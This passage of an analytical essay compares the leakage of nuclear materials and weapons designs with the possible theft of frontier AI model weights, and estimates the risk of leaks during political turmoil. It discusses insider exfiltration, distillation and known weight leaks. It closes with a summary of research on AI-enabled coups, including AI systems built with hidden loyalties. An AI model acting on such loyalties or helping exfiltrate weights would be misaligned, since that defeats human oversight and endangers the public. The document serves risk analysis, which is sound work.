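The list is probably incomplete, and some of its details are disputed. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* lists 13 significant cases and treats all of them as confirmed, except possibly one in St. Petersburg in 1993. That case may be the theft that the IAEA dates to 1994. The total also depends on counting rules. The IAEA (2019) counts 14 trafficking incidents involving these materials up to 2018, one fewer than the number of deliberate cases in Bunn's table, which stops in 2007.

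More importantly, these cases include only thieves who were caught. When Georgian police seized 79.5 grams of uranium in 2006, Sokov saw reason to think it was a sample from a much larger batch, probably stolen years earlier. In 2011 police in Moldova arrested six people who had 4.4 grams and claimed they could supply nine kilograms for $31 million. Moldovan officials believed members of the ring who were still free had a kilogram. Smugglers often exaggerate, but a seller who really had nine kilograms would also start by showing a few grams.

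Large seizures stopped in the mid-1990s. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) dates the most recent kilogram-scale seizure to 1994. That conflicts with the Moscow case of June 1995, unless the IAEA now dates that case by the theft rather than the seizure. The Arms Control Association describes the weapons-grade cases after 2001 as minuscule.

### Did turmoil cause the thefts?

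Smirnov began stealing bomb material within about five months of the Soviet breakup, and the collapse gave him both his motive and his opportunity. Bunn points out that the known thefts did not happen in the midst of political turmoil, which is true if turmoil means only the days when people are fighting over the capital. If losses in the next few years count, one of the six episodes led to thefts of material. That is 17 percent, but the estimate is very rough, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 64 percent.

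One possible theft did coincide with fighting. Up to two kilograms of highly enriched uranium reportedly disappeared between 1992 and 1997 from a physics institute in Sukhumi, the capital of Abkhazia, which had broken away from Georgia in a war. The conflict kept investigators out for years. The Moscow Times' *In Stalin's Bomb Laboratory, Dreams of Preservation* mentions a United Nations inspection that found all the nuclear material in order. If the inspectors were wrong, this would be one of the largest known thefts, and the uranium would still be missing.

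Stable states lose material as well. In the mid-1960s hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium apparently went missing from a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. At the time, the American government had no rules on how companies should guard such material. Bunn thinks the evidence, on balance, suggests that the plant's senior managers gave it to Israel, though he doubts anyone will ever know for sure. If he is right, the largest theft on record took place in one of the most stable nuclear-armed states and involved many times more material than all the post-Soviet seizures combined. Turmoil made theft easier in Russia, but weak accounting and dishonest insiders can be enough for theft to happen in a stable state.

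### What American money bought

In late 1991 the US Congress voted to help the Soviet Union secure and dismantle its weapons. The law's sponsors were Richard Lugar and Sam Nunn, the senator who had asked Gorbachev about his nuclear controls that September. The Nunn-Lugar program and later, larger Department of Energy programs paid for secure rail cars and storage for warheads, and for fences, alarms and radiation monitors at sites like Luch. They also helped plants replace handwritten ledgers with computers.

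In other cases the United States removed the material. In 1994 it flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a plant in Kazakhstan, more than fifty times the uranium in the table above. The Carnegie Endowment described a similar operation in Georgia in 1998 and warned that the material recovered there was a small part of a much larger problem. The operation removed 4.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it low-enriched. A former official who worked on it thought it had removed all the highly enriched uranium in the country, according to the Belfer Center's *All HEU Removed from Georgia, Again*. Years later, the IAEA announced the removal of another 1.83 kilograms.

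It is hard to say how much theft this prevented. Large seizures had stopped by the mid-1990s, before most Russian sites had their new equipment. Some of the early seizures came from stings by police posing as buyers, so fewer stings would have meant fewer seizures. The removals are the most convincing part of the program, because nobody could steal that uranium from its old site anymore. But they depended on host governments being willing to give up the uranium and on someone knowing where it was.

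### How warhead plans left Pakistan

A. Q. Khan, the laboratory head who sold Pakistan's nuclear technology abroad, also dealt in warhead designs. Tertrais writes that Khan's network copied the plans for three Pakistani warheads in the 1990s. The network gave the first design, which was originally Chinese, to at least one country, Libya. It digitized the other two, which were more advanced, and may have passed them on to other governments or groups.

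Copying the plans left the originals in place, so an inventory would have found all three sets of drawings. Once the plans were digital, nobody could know how many copies existed. The buyers still needed uranium or plutonium and the skill to build a weapon, which is one reason the leak did less damage than it might have.

Feroz Khan blames the network partly on pressure to keep the nuclear program funded and partly on a "peculiar diffusion" of power at the top, which ended only when Musharraf took control. That description fits the years after 1988, when the president, prime minister and army chief shared or disputed authority over the program.

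The dates only partly support this explanation. Gregory Giles, a defense analyst who also wrote for Sokolski and Tertrais, notes that Iran told the IAEA its dealings with the network began in 1987. General Zia was then both president and army chief. The dealings continued until at least 1995, two years after the nuclear files had moved to army headquarters. Divided authority may explain why nobody stopped the network as it grew, but it does not explain how the network began. Coups explain even less, since Zia's came ten years before the first known sale to Iran and Musharraf's came twelve years after it.

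Accounts also differ on whether this was a leak at all. A. Q. Khan claimed that army leaders knew about and supported his help to Iran and North Korea. Khalid Kidwai, who then ran the Strategic Plans Division, admitted in 2006 that the state had failed in its oversight but denied that it was complicit. If A. Q. Khan told the truth, some of what looks like theft was unofficial export policy.

People can also take expertise out of state control. Giles cites Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former senior official of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, who discussed nuclear weapons with Osama bin Laden.

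Shortly before the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine allegedly obtained manuals for maintaining nuclear weapons from a Russian weapons laboratory. Giles attributes this to "bureaucratic autopilot", meaning officials kept handling requests as usual while the country fell apart. If so, the transfer would not have required force. But weapons secrets can also leak without a domestic crisis, as they did when Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs in the 1940s.

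### How to read a close call

Materials and designs certainly escaped, but for weapons there are only close calls, and the same close call can support opposite conclusions. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organizations learn from rare events. They argue that a pilot avoiding a collision "provides evidence both for the threat and for its irrelevance". An airline could conclude that its planes come close to crashing, or that its pilots are good at avoiding crashes.

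Close calls still contain some information. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, who also writes about nuclear risk, compares them to a coin that wobbles on its edge before it falls. Recording only heads or tails leaves out the wobble, which is evidence about how the coin is weighted.

Pauly and Sagan, in *The Conundrum of Close Calls*, their chapter of the 2013 volume, suggest three tests for judging how serious such an episode was. The first is how close it came to a loss. For example, a power plant has a closer call if four of its five safety devices fail than if two do. The second is whether planned safeguards or luck prevented the loss. The third is whether the organization learned enough to make a repeat less likely. The table applies the tests to the six episodes, with the Soviet one in two parts.

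| Episode | How close? | What prevented a loss? | What changed afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1961 | Rebels controlled the regional command but sent no force | One general's choice, and a short coup | De Gaulle took sole authority over nuclear use |
| China, 1966–69 | Radicals tried to occupy nuclear sites | Troops and martial law, after the trouble began | Warheads moved to a central mountain store |
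| Baku, January 1990 | Perhaps very close, on one anonymous account | Improvised cannon fire | Moscow withdrew tactical weapons from most republics |
| Moscow, August 1991 | Plotters held all three briefcases at some point | Commanders refused to cooperate | New guards for leaders, same command system |
| Moscow, October 1993 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pakistan, 1999 | Two men claimed to be army chief for a few hours | The senior commanders took one side | A formal command authority |
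| Russia, 2023 | About 100 km from a storage site | A deal with the mutineers | Unknown |

The second test gives the most worrying answers, because in none of these cases is it clear that a safeguard planned for a domestic crisis prevented the loss. At Reggan, nobody could have set off the device promptly without the automatic machinery in the test tower, which would have hindered a thief. But Pauly and Sagan wonder whether the designers chose this arrangement for security or for technical convenience. Giles concludes that France's system failed safe through luck rather than design. The French government apparently sent no reinforcements, and there is no record that it told the scientists to destroy key components if rebels arrived. At Baku, people on the runway had to improvise. Pauly and Sagan cite an American energy official who said that once a firefight starts, the outcome is a matter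 of chance.

Planned safeguards such as coded locks and separate storage went untested, but they might have mattered a great deal if anyone had reached the weapons.

States did better on the third test, at least with custody. China and the Soviet Union both moved weapons away from danger, and the Soviet withdrawal proved useful within two years. States were slower to fix problems in top-level command, and Moscow apparently left its command system unchanged after August 1991.

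### The optimists and the pessimists

The optimists and pessimists whom Feaver compares in Sokolski and Tertrais would read these events differently. Optimists trust command systems to hold, and they expect new nuclear states to recognize how unusual the weapons are and to borrow good practices. Much of the record fits their view. Soviet nuclear custodians stayed disciplined while their country collapsed. Ukraine wanted a say over its weapons, but international norms against proliferation limited what it could do, and American diplomacy helped settle the matter. De Gaulle's order reached Reggan, and officers there carried it out. China had tighter custody after the Cultural Revolution than before it. Pakistan's changes of ruler led to no known close call.

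Pessimists expect procedures to matter more than hardware, and the people who carry them out to matter most. They also expect hasty fixes to cause new problems. Much of the record fits these expectations too. Soviet discipline depended on loyalty to a state that disappeared, and on pay that the state could no longer provide. The rushed withdrawal of warheads left some stores overcrowded and their records in disorder. Overlapping commands at Reggan left the choice largely to one general, and the nuclear part crossed the desert in a small car. China's weapons engineers joined rival factions. Pakistan may have had accidents that outsiders haven't heard of.

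Optimists and pessimists mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what would have happened had events gone slightly differently. For example, if General Thiry had sided with the rebels, an optimist would expect the scientists to have sabotaged the device, while a pessimist would not want to rely on that. Six episodes are too few to settle the disagreement.

The evidence on materials and designs is more one-sided, because some did escape state control. Feaver himself thinks that a system that could produce the A. Q. Khan network was not healthy. Optimists can fairly reply that police recovered the uranium they know about and that no terrorist has used a nuclear bomb, but both points concern what happened after the state had lost control.

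### Small things and copies

Most of what escaped state control was either small or easy to copy. A warhead is usually heavy, has a serial number and leaves an obvious gap if taken. Uranium at a fuel plant can be taken a little at a time, and its operators expect to lose small amounts. Someone can copy a plan without removing the original. Most of the thieves were insiders, often looking for money, and they worked over months or years. The rebels and mutineers who worried governments most are not known to have got away with anything nuclear.

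Warheads were also better guarded than uranium, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and security. The Soviet Union's portable nuclear devices offer a partial test, because they were small and presumably valuable to a thief. Russia lost track of some of them on paper, but there is no good evidence that anybody stole one. Because each device was a separate object, officials could match it to an entry in a register with enough effort, as Denisov's commission eventually did. At Luch, by contrast, the records showed nothing missing when an employee carried out 60 grams of uranium in a pocket.

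## How does a stolen AI model differ from a nuclear weapon?

A stolen AI model is more like the warhead plans that A. Q. Khan's network copied than a warhead, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. Several other differences also make a model easier to lose than a bomb, but a few make it harder to lose or less damaging once lost.

### Which states could steal a frontier model?

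The usual security standard for AI models comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on security and AI. It sorts attackers into five categories, from amateurs to the most capable states carrying out their few top-priority operations, and sets a security level for each. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by leading intelligence services, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority ones. RAND thought at the time that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary defenses might take about five years.

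OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below level 3 in December 2026, according to assessments reported by the Financial Times and summarized in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without seeing its internal systems. But Faisal points out that Anthropic's own August risk report called sophisticated insiders and state hackers using novel methods "out of scope" for its safeguards. The company added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

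China appears in the warnings more often than any other state. Russia has also shown the necessary skill. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the lead author of the 2024 study, describes the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019 and is attributed by researchers to Russian foreign intelligence. The hackers had about 14 months of undetected access to their targets, including several US government departments and Microsoft. North Korea has skilled hackers too, but few of the chips it would need to run a frontier model at scale. American agencies could presumably steal a model as well, but they have less reason to, since most of the best models are American.

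The evidence that these states could steal a model is stronger than the evidence that any of them has. As of early December 2026, no such theft had been publicly confirmed, and the latest warnings are about weak defenses rather than a known theft.

RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same five levels to something else a thief might want, the techniques and know-how behind better models. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a state that stole two years' worth of them could train an equally capable model with about an eighth of the computing. These techniques are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A collapsing state could therefore lose them when researchers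 left the country, even if no one took a copy of the weights.

### Imitation is not theft of the weights

Developers can also imitate a model without taking its weights. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The practice is often legitimate, as the online journal Just Security notes, but some companies have used fraudulent accounts to get the outputs.

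In April 2026 the White House accused China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models since at least late 2024.

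Training a model on another model's outputs, which headlines call stealing, creates a different risk from stealing the weights. The imitator gets a new model that is usually weaker than the original. Several of the six companies also publish their models' weights, so a coup wouldn't give anyone access to those models that they didn't already have. The campaigns show how badly these companies want American capabilities. They are also weak evidence that the companies don't have stolen weights, because a company with the weights could generate as many outputs as it liked on its own computers. An intelligence service might still have a stolen model and not share it.

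### Nobody can count the copies

Officials can check warheads against a register, but after deleting a model from one computer, they still don't know whether copies exist on others. A foreign government also couldn't fly a lost model out of the country, as the United States did with the uranium from Kazakhstan. The holder of a model is therefore less likely to notice a leak and cannot undo one.

AI companies have already had model weights leak. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND describes at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time. In both cases the likely source was someone with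 authorized access, and neither leak was related to political turmoil.

A frontier model's size gives it some protection against theft over a network, where moving terabytes is easier to notice than moving a document, but it is not much of an obstacle to someone inside the building. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at four bits each, a common compressed format, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

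A state may also be able to guard a stolen model better than the company it was stolen from. An AI company has to keep its models online for customers, which RAND considers one of the main obstacles to isolating them. Mehta reports that Rosen, the former White House official, also says tighter security would slow the companies' research. A government that wanted the model only for espionage could keep it in one building, with no outside connection and a few vetted operators. That would make a leak much less likely, but it would greatly limit what the government could do with the model.

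### Encryption protects only a model that nobody is using

A state can encrypt a stolen model and keep the key elsewhere, which is the nearest equivalent of a permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The lock only delays someone who has the weapon and enough skill, but good encryption could hold for decades if nobody finds the key or a flaw in the method. A thief who took an encrypted drive might therefore be unable to use the model on it.

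The two differ more once deployed. A warhead can stay locked while it sits on a missile, ready to fire. To run a model, operators normally have to decrypt the weights into the computer's memory, where someone with enough access can copy them. RAND recommends specialized hardware that keeps weights encrypted for more of this process, but a state would have to set it up on its own machines and trust whoever ran them.

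The developer's safeguards can't replace encryption. A thief who runs the model privately avoids the company's monitoring, and Nevo points out that further training can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

A state that secretly holds a stolen model benefits only by using it, so at least one decrypted copy will probably be running most of the time. A nuclear weapon can deter attacks while stored in a tunnel. China wanted its warheads mainly as a deterrent, so it kept them apart from its missiles for decades.

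### Chips, power and staff

Running a stolen model takes a lot of equipment. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in the compressed format would require 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which might cost half a million dollars. Serving thousands of analysts or hacking teams at once would take a data center with reliable power and engineers to run it.

This constrains a state much more than it does a terrorist group. A state wants to run many copies, which requires more machines and gives more people access to the weights. A group planning one attack could make do with one copy, on chips it bought or rented. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. For a group that could already afford to build a biological weapon, computing would be a minor expense.

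Turmoil might shut down a data center by cutting off its electricity or driving away its staff. That would stop the government from using the model but would not destroy the weights, which a technician could still carry out on a drive.

A warhead with its codes can destroy a city, while a running model can only advise on making a weapon or write software for an attack. The people running it still need materials, equipment and others to help carry out the plan. The leak of a model is therefore less likely to lead to mass deaths than the loss of a working warhead. How much less likely depends on the model, since a more capable one might do more of the work itself.

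### Who would have custody?

Nuclear-armed states have usually given custody of their weapons to one specialized organization with carefully selected staff and few other duties, such as China's 22 Base or Russia's 12th Main Directorate. There is no reason to expect the same for a stolen model. The intelligence service that took the model might keep it, or might give it to the army, a state laboratory, or a company with enough chips. Just Security warns that capabilities extracted by Chinese companies could reach the country's military and intelligence services, because government policy encourages civilian and military developers to share technology. Stolen weights could also move in the opposite direction, from a spy agency to a company.

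Each additional organization adds employees who might copy the model and makes it harder to know who is responsible for it. But a coup might not affect these organizations. If the army fought over the capital while a contractor ran the model in another province, the contractor's staff might go to work as usual. Its engineers might never receive orders from anyone involved in the coup, whereas the guards of a nuclear arsenal would have to decide whose orders to follow.

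A secret model is also less likely than a bomb to become a symbol of who governs, so people fighting for power might ignore it and are less likely to seize it deliberately. A general is unlikely to telephone the computing center and ask the staff to keep the model for him, as Challe did when he telephoned Thiry at Reggan about the bomb.

Secrecy does little to prevent theft by insiders, which is how most nuclear material and designs got out. It might even make such theft easier, because a new government that doesn't know about the model won't send anyone to guard it. The most worrying person is an underpaid insider like Leonid Smirnov. Overall, a stolen model seems less likely than a nuclear weapon to be captured by a rebel army and more likely to be taken by an employee.

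### How long does a stolen model stay useful?

The most reassuring difference is that a stolen model goes out of date. A warhead can last for decades with maintenance, and a 1960s bomb design could still destroy a city. A stolen model gives its holder an advantage only until anyone can download an equally capable one. After that, a group that wants such a model doesn't need to steal it or wait for a coup.

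Nevo correctly objects that a model that can help someone do something terrible remains just as dangerous after the company has a better one. But whether a leak adds to the danger depends on how the stolen model compares with the best open-weight model, not with the company's next product. Once an open-weight model catches up, the danger remains but no longer depends on who is guarding the stolen copy.

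Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, meaning those available only through their developers:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of an open-weight model on a general index and looks back to the first day that a publicly available closed model reached it.
- The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using its own index. For hacking ability alone, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports Epoch's separate measurement from October 2026.
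- The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task models can complete, measured by the time it would take a person.
- *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks. Eight of them have questions that are not public, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

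| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

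A lag is not quite the same thing as a useful life. Suppose a state steals a model h months before its public release, and an open-weight model matches it c months after release. The useful life is then

U = h + c

with h negative if the theft comes after the release.

Raschka's dates can be used to work out c for two Anthropic models. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. On 4 November, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 and about the same as Fable 5.1. A state that stole each model on its release day would have had an advantage for about 64 days with Fable 5.1 and 148 days with Fable 5, or fewer with Fable 5 if another open-weight model matched it sooner. The useful life varies this much because open-weight models improve in jumps, so a thief with unlucky timing keeps the advantage for only a couple of months.

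Raschka also found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. That lag doesn't matter here, because a group that wanted a capable model would download the Chinese one.

The hacking estimates are probably a better guide to dangerous uses than the general ones, but some of them conflict. The US government's testing center, CAISI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. By that measure, it was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. None of the estimates specifically measures ability in biology, which may matter most to a group that wants to cause mass casualties.

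Three to seven months seems a reasonable estimate of how long a model stolen on its release day would stay useful, though anything from two to ten months would fit the evidence. There is no clear trend. The hacking gap has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

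### What could make the useful life longer

All of these estimates start from the day a closed model became available to the public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A spy with access to a company's released models might well be able to get its unreleased ones too. If a state stole a model six months before release, the estimate would rise from 3–7 months to 9–13. If the company never released the model because it was too dangerous, there would be no release date to count from, and the stolen copy would stay useful until open-weight developers built an equally capable model on their own.

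They might also decide not to publish what they have. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights while it did more safety work. Z.ai did later release the weights, and Barry ranks the model first among open-weight models for hacking. But if developers removed dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, or if governments banned the most capable ones, a stolen model could keep an advantage in those areas for years, even after freely available models had overtaken it at everything else. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A successful ban would make ordinary misuse harder, but it would also make every stolen model more valuable.

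A state could also steal more than one model. The Russian hackers in the SolarWinds campaign kept their access for more than a year. A state with similar access to an AI company could steal each better model as it appeared, so it would always have a valuable model that it could lose. The risk would last as long as the access did, plus the useful life of the last model stolen. A forecast based on one theft and a five-month window would be much too low for such a state.

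Delays, however, shorten the time a stolen model stays ahead. A state that steals a model two months after its release, then spends a month getting it to run, may have only a few weeks left before an open-weight model catches up.

### The Shadow Brokers

The closest digital precedent is the loss of the NSA's hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a set of tools online and offered to auction more. The NSA never publicly confirmed that the tools were its own, but security researchers and former employees had little doubt.

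The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, but at least one tool still exploited a flaw that the network equipment maker Cisco had not known about. So that tool had stayed useful for at least three years, far longer than a stolen AI model is likely to.

In March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, Microsoft released a fix for several flaws in Windows. A month later the Shadow Brokers published tools that exploited them, including one called EternalBlue. Criminals were soon using the tools to take over computers and mine cryptocurrency. Two much larger attacks followed:

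- **WannaCry, 12 May 2017.** This program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.
- **NotPetya, 27 June 2017.** This one looked like a demand for ransom, but its victims had no practical way to recover their files. The target was Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at more than $10 billion.

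Within 11 weeks of the April release, two hostile states and an unknown number of criminals had reused tools that the United States had spent years developing. The NSA could not get the tools back. Microsoft's fix limited the damage, but many organizations had not installed it.

The United States has no episodes in the strict count of turmoil, but two of its most secretive agencies, the NSA and the CIA, had their hacking tools published within seven months of each other. A CIA employee gave that agency's tools to WikiLeaks. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools. Around the same time, prosecutors charged two people with taking classified NSA material home, but never charged either with supplying the Shadow Brokers. One of them, a contractor named Harold Martin, had some 50 terabytes of data, as much as dozens of compressed copies of Kimi K3.

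This is a strong reason not to treat political turmoil as the only way a state could lose a stolen model. The rate of such losses is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many secret collections of hacking tools have not leaked. The NSA also had to send its tools into other people's networks to use them, which gave its targets a chance to capture them, whereas a state can run a model entirely on its own machines.

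A leaked model would be worse in other ways. Microsoft could fix the flaws that EternalBlue exploited, but there is no single fix for a model that helps with many kinds of attack. The Shadow Brokers also announced what they had, whereas a group planning an attack with a stolen model would have no reason to. Even in the Shadow Brokers case, the newest files in the first batch were about three years old when the group announced them, so someone else may have had the tools for that long before the public heard of the theft.

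## What probability follows for states that may hold stolen models?

The chance that a stolen model leaks during a political crisis depends on how many states hold one, how often those states fall into turmoil, how long the model stays ahead of models anyone can download, and how often a crisis leads to a leak. Nuclear history gives a rough rate of turmoil but only loose limits on how often a crisis leads to a leak, and the number of states holding a stolen model is a guess.

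### The formula and a worked example

If turmoil begins at random and at a steady rate, as the Poisson method assumes, the chance of at least one leak through turmoil is

P = 1 − e^(−N × r × T × q)

where N is the number of holders, r is the yearly rate at which turmoil begins in each, T is the number of years for which each has a model better than any free one, and q is the chance that an episode leads to a leak. Setting q to 1 gives the chance that at least one holder falls into turmoil, whether or not anything leaks.

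Any list of states holding stolen models is hypothetical, since nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The number of holders depends partly on AI companies' defenses. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more to protect their models and should be required to.

Suppose that China, Russia and North Korea each hold a stolen model. Their combined historical rate of turmoil is about 2.5 percent a year per state, which gives these results:

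| Period | At least one holder enters turmoil | Leak, if q is 10% | Leak, if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| One year | 7% | 0.75% | 3.7% |
| Five years | 31% | 3.7% | 17% |

The rate is based on only four episodes, so the 7 percent probability for one year could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percent. The one-year and five-year rows assume that each state keeps a leading model throughout, which would probably require stealing new models as the old ones go out of date. The six-month row is a better estimate for a single theft.

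The formula works even if the three states are not equally unstable, because it depends only on the sum of their rates. North Korea is the least plausible holder, since it has few suitable chips. Leaving it out lowers the one-year chance of turmoil only from about 7 percent to about 6 percent, because all four episodes happened in the other two states.

The 10 to 50 percent range for the chance of a leak is a judgment. None of the six nuclear episodes led to a known loss of a weapon, but one led to thefts of bomb material. Copying a model is easier than stealing a weapon or bomb material, which is a reason to go higher than one in six. A reason to go lower is that a model can become outdated within months. The uranium Leonid Smirnov stole was still as useful months after the Soviet breakup, but a technician who waited that long to steal a model might get one no better than those available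 for free.

### Which input matters most?

If three states hold stolen models, each state's annual rate of turmoil is 2.5 percent, and turmoil has a 25 percent chance of causing a leak, then the risk of such a leak over one year is about 1.9 percent. The next table varies one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Risk | High value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | 1 | 0.6% | 6 | 3.7% |
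| Yearly rate of turmoil | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| Time with a leading model | 2 months | 0.3% | 5 years | 8.9% |
| Chance of a leak per episode | 1% | 0.07% | 50% | 3.7% |

The chance of a leak matters most, because the evidence doesn't rule out very low values. One percent seems too low for something that fits on a small drive, but a well-run state might keep the chance that low. Anyone who is sure it is at least 10 percent can ignore the bottom left of the table, and the time then matters most. The time depends largely on whether a state steals one model or keeps its access to the company for years.

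The rate of turmoil, which takes the most historical work to estimate, comes third. Using the 1.2 percent rate for all nuclear-armed states would roughly halve the result. Adding more holders might matter less than it does in the table, since the next three states to steal a model could well be more stable than these.

The table also leaves out the possibility that no state holds stolen models. A forecaster who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that these three states hold them, and otherwise expects no holders, should lower the 1.9 percent to about 0.4 percent.

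### Leaks in calm times

A stable state can also lose its model. Each holder's yearly risk of a leak through turmoil is the yearly rate of turmoil multiplied by the chance that turmoil leads to a leak, or about 0.25 to 1.25 percent. Turmoil is the larger danger only if a stable holder's yearly risk of a leak is lower than that.

The closest evidence on leaks in calm times is the publication of NSA and CIA hacking tools. Suppose that ten agencies worldwide have each kept a large secret collection of such tools for 20 years, and that those two leaks were the only big ones. That would be two leaks in 200 agency-years, or 1 percent a year, and turmoil would be the larger danger only if at least 40 percent of crises led to a leak. Counting only the two agencies known to have had leaks gives 5 percent a year, which would make leaks in calm times the larger danger even if every crisis led to one.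 The 5 percent figure is surely too high because it leaves out agencies with no known leaks, but the 1 percent figure relies on invented numbers and assumes that no big leak stayed secret.

Other cases suggest that the known leaks are not flukes. In February 2026 a court in Washington sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defense contractor, to 87 months in prison. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. He also signed contracts that provided for follow-on support. The contractor was supposed to sell these tools only to the United States and selected allies. Williams was a senior manager in a stable country.

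A state that keeps its stolen model isolated could do much better than this, but if it uses the model widely, calm years probably pose more danger than turmoil does.

### From a leak to an attack

If a technician sells a model to another intelligence service, that leak probably won't cause mass deaths. For a leak to do so, the model must still be better than freely available ones when it reaches people who want to kill many others. Those people must be able to run it, then obtain materials and carry out a plan that would have failed without it.

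Most known sellers wanted money, and groups that want mass casualties are rarely the highest bidders. Williams's buyer openly advertised to customers that included the Russian government. But stolen capabilities can spread beyond their first buyer. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) describes a kit for breaking into iPhones that, according to the security company iVerify, spread from commercial surveillance vendors to states and eventually to criminals. Nobody has established how it passed between them. If someone posts a stolen model online, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, the choice of buyer no longer matters, because anyone with enough chips can run it.

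Suppose one leak in ten reaches such a group in time, and one such group in twenty then carries out an attack it could not otherwise have managed. Both figures are invented. Under these assumptions, the yearly risk falls from 1.9 percent to about 1 in 10,000. If the attack killed a million people, the expected toll would still be about 100 deaths a year. The one-in-twenty figure is the part of the estimate most likely to change as models improve, because a model that did more of the work itself would raise it.

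### Could AI make coups easier?

All of this assumes that the political future resembles the past. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that it might not. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- A head of state or a company's leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
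- Someone who helps build AI systems could give them hidden loyalties, which would then spread to the army and government along with the systems.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely, whether by foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the systems, or leaders already in office. A successful cyberattack on such an army would be especially useful to an enemy because it could give them control of the weapons instead of just disabling them.

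The best evidence for the argument is how much refusal has mattered. In August 1991 three Soviet commanders refused to cooperate with the coup plotters, and key army units disobeyed orders. Machines built to obey the defense minister might have carried out those orders. Refusal doesn't always work, though. Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989, but they went in without him.

This is evidence about people, and no state yet has an army that could seize a capital without them. Automation would also remove some sources of turmoil, such as the contract dispute that led Wagner to mutiny. If AI mainly helped coups succeed, the number of attempts would rise only if more plotters then thought a coup worth trying.

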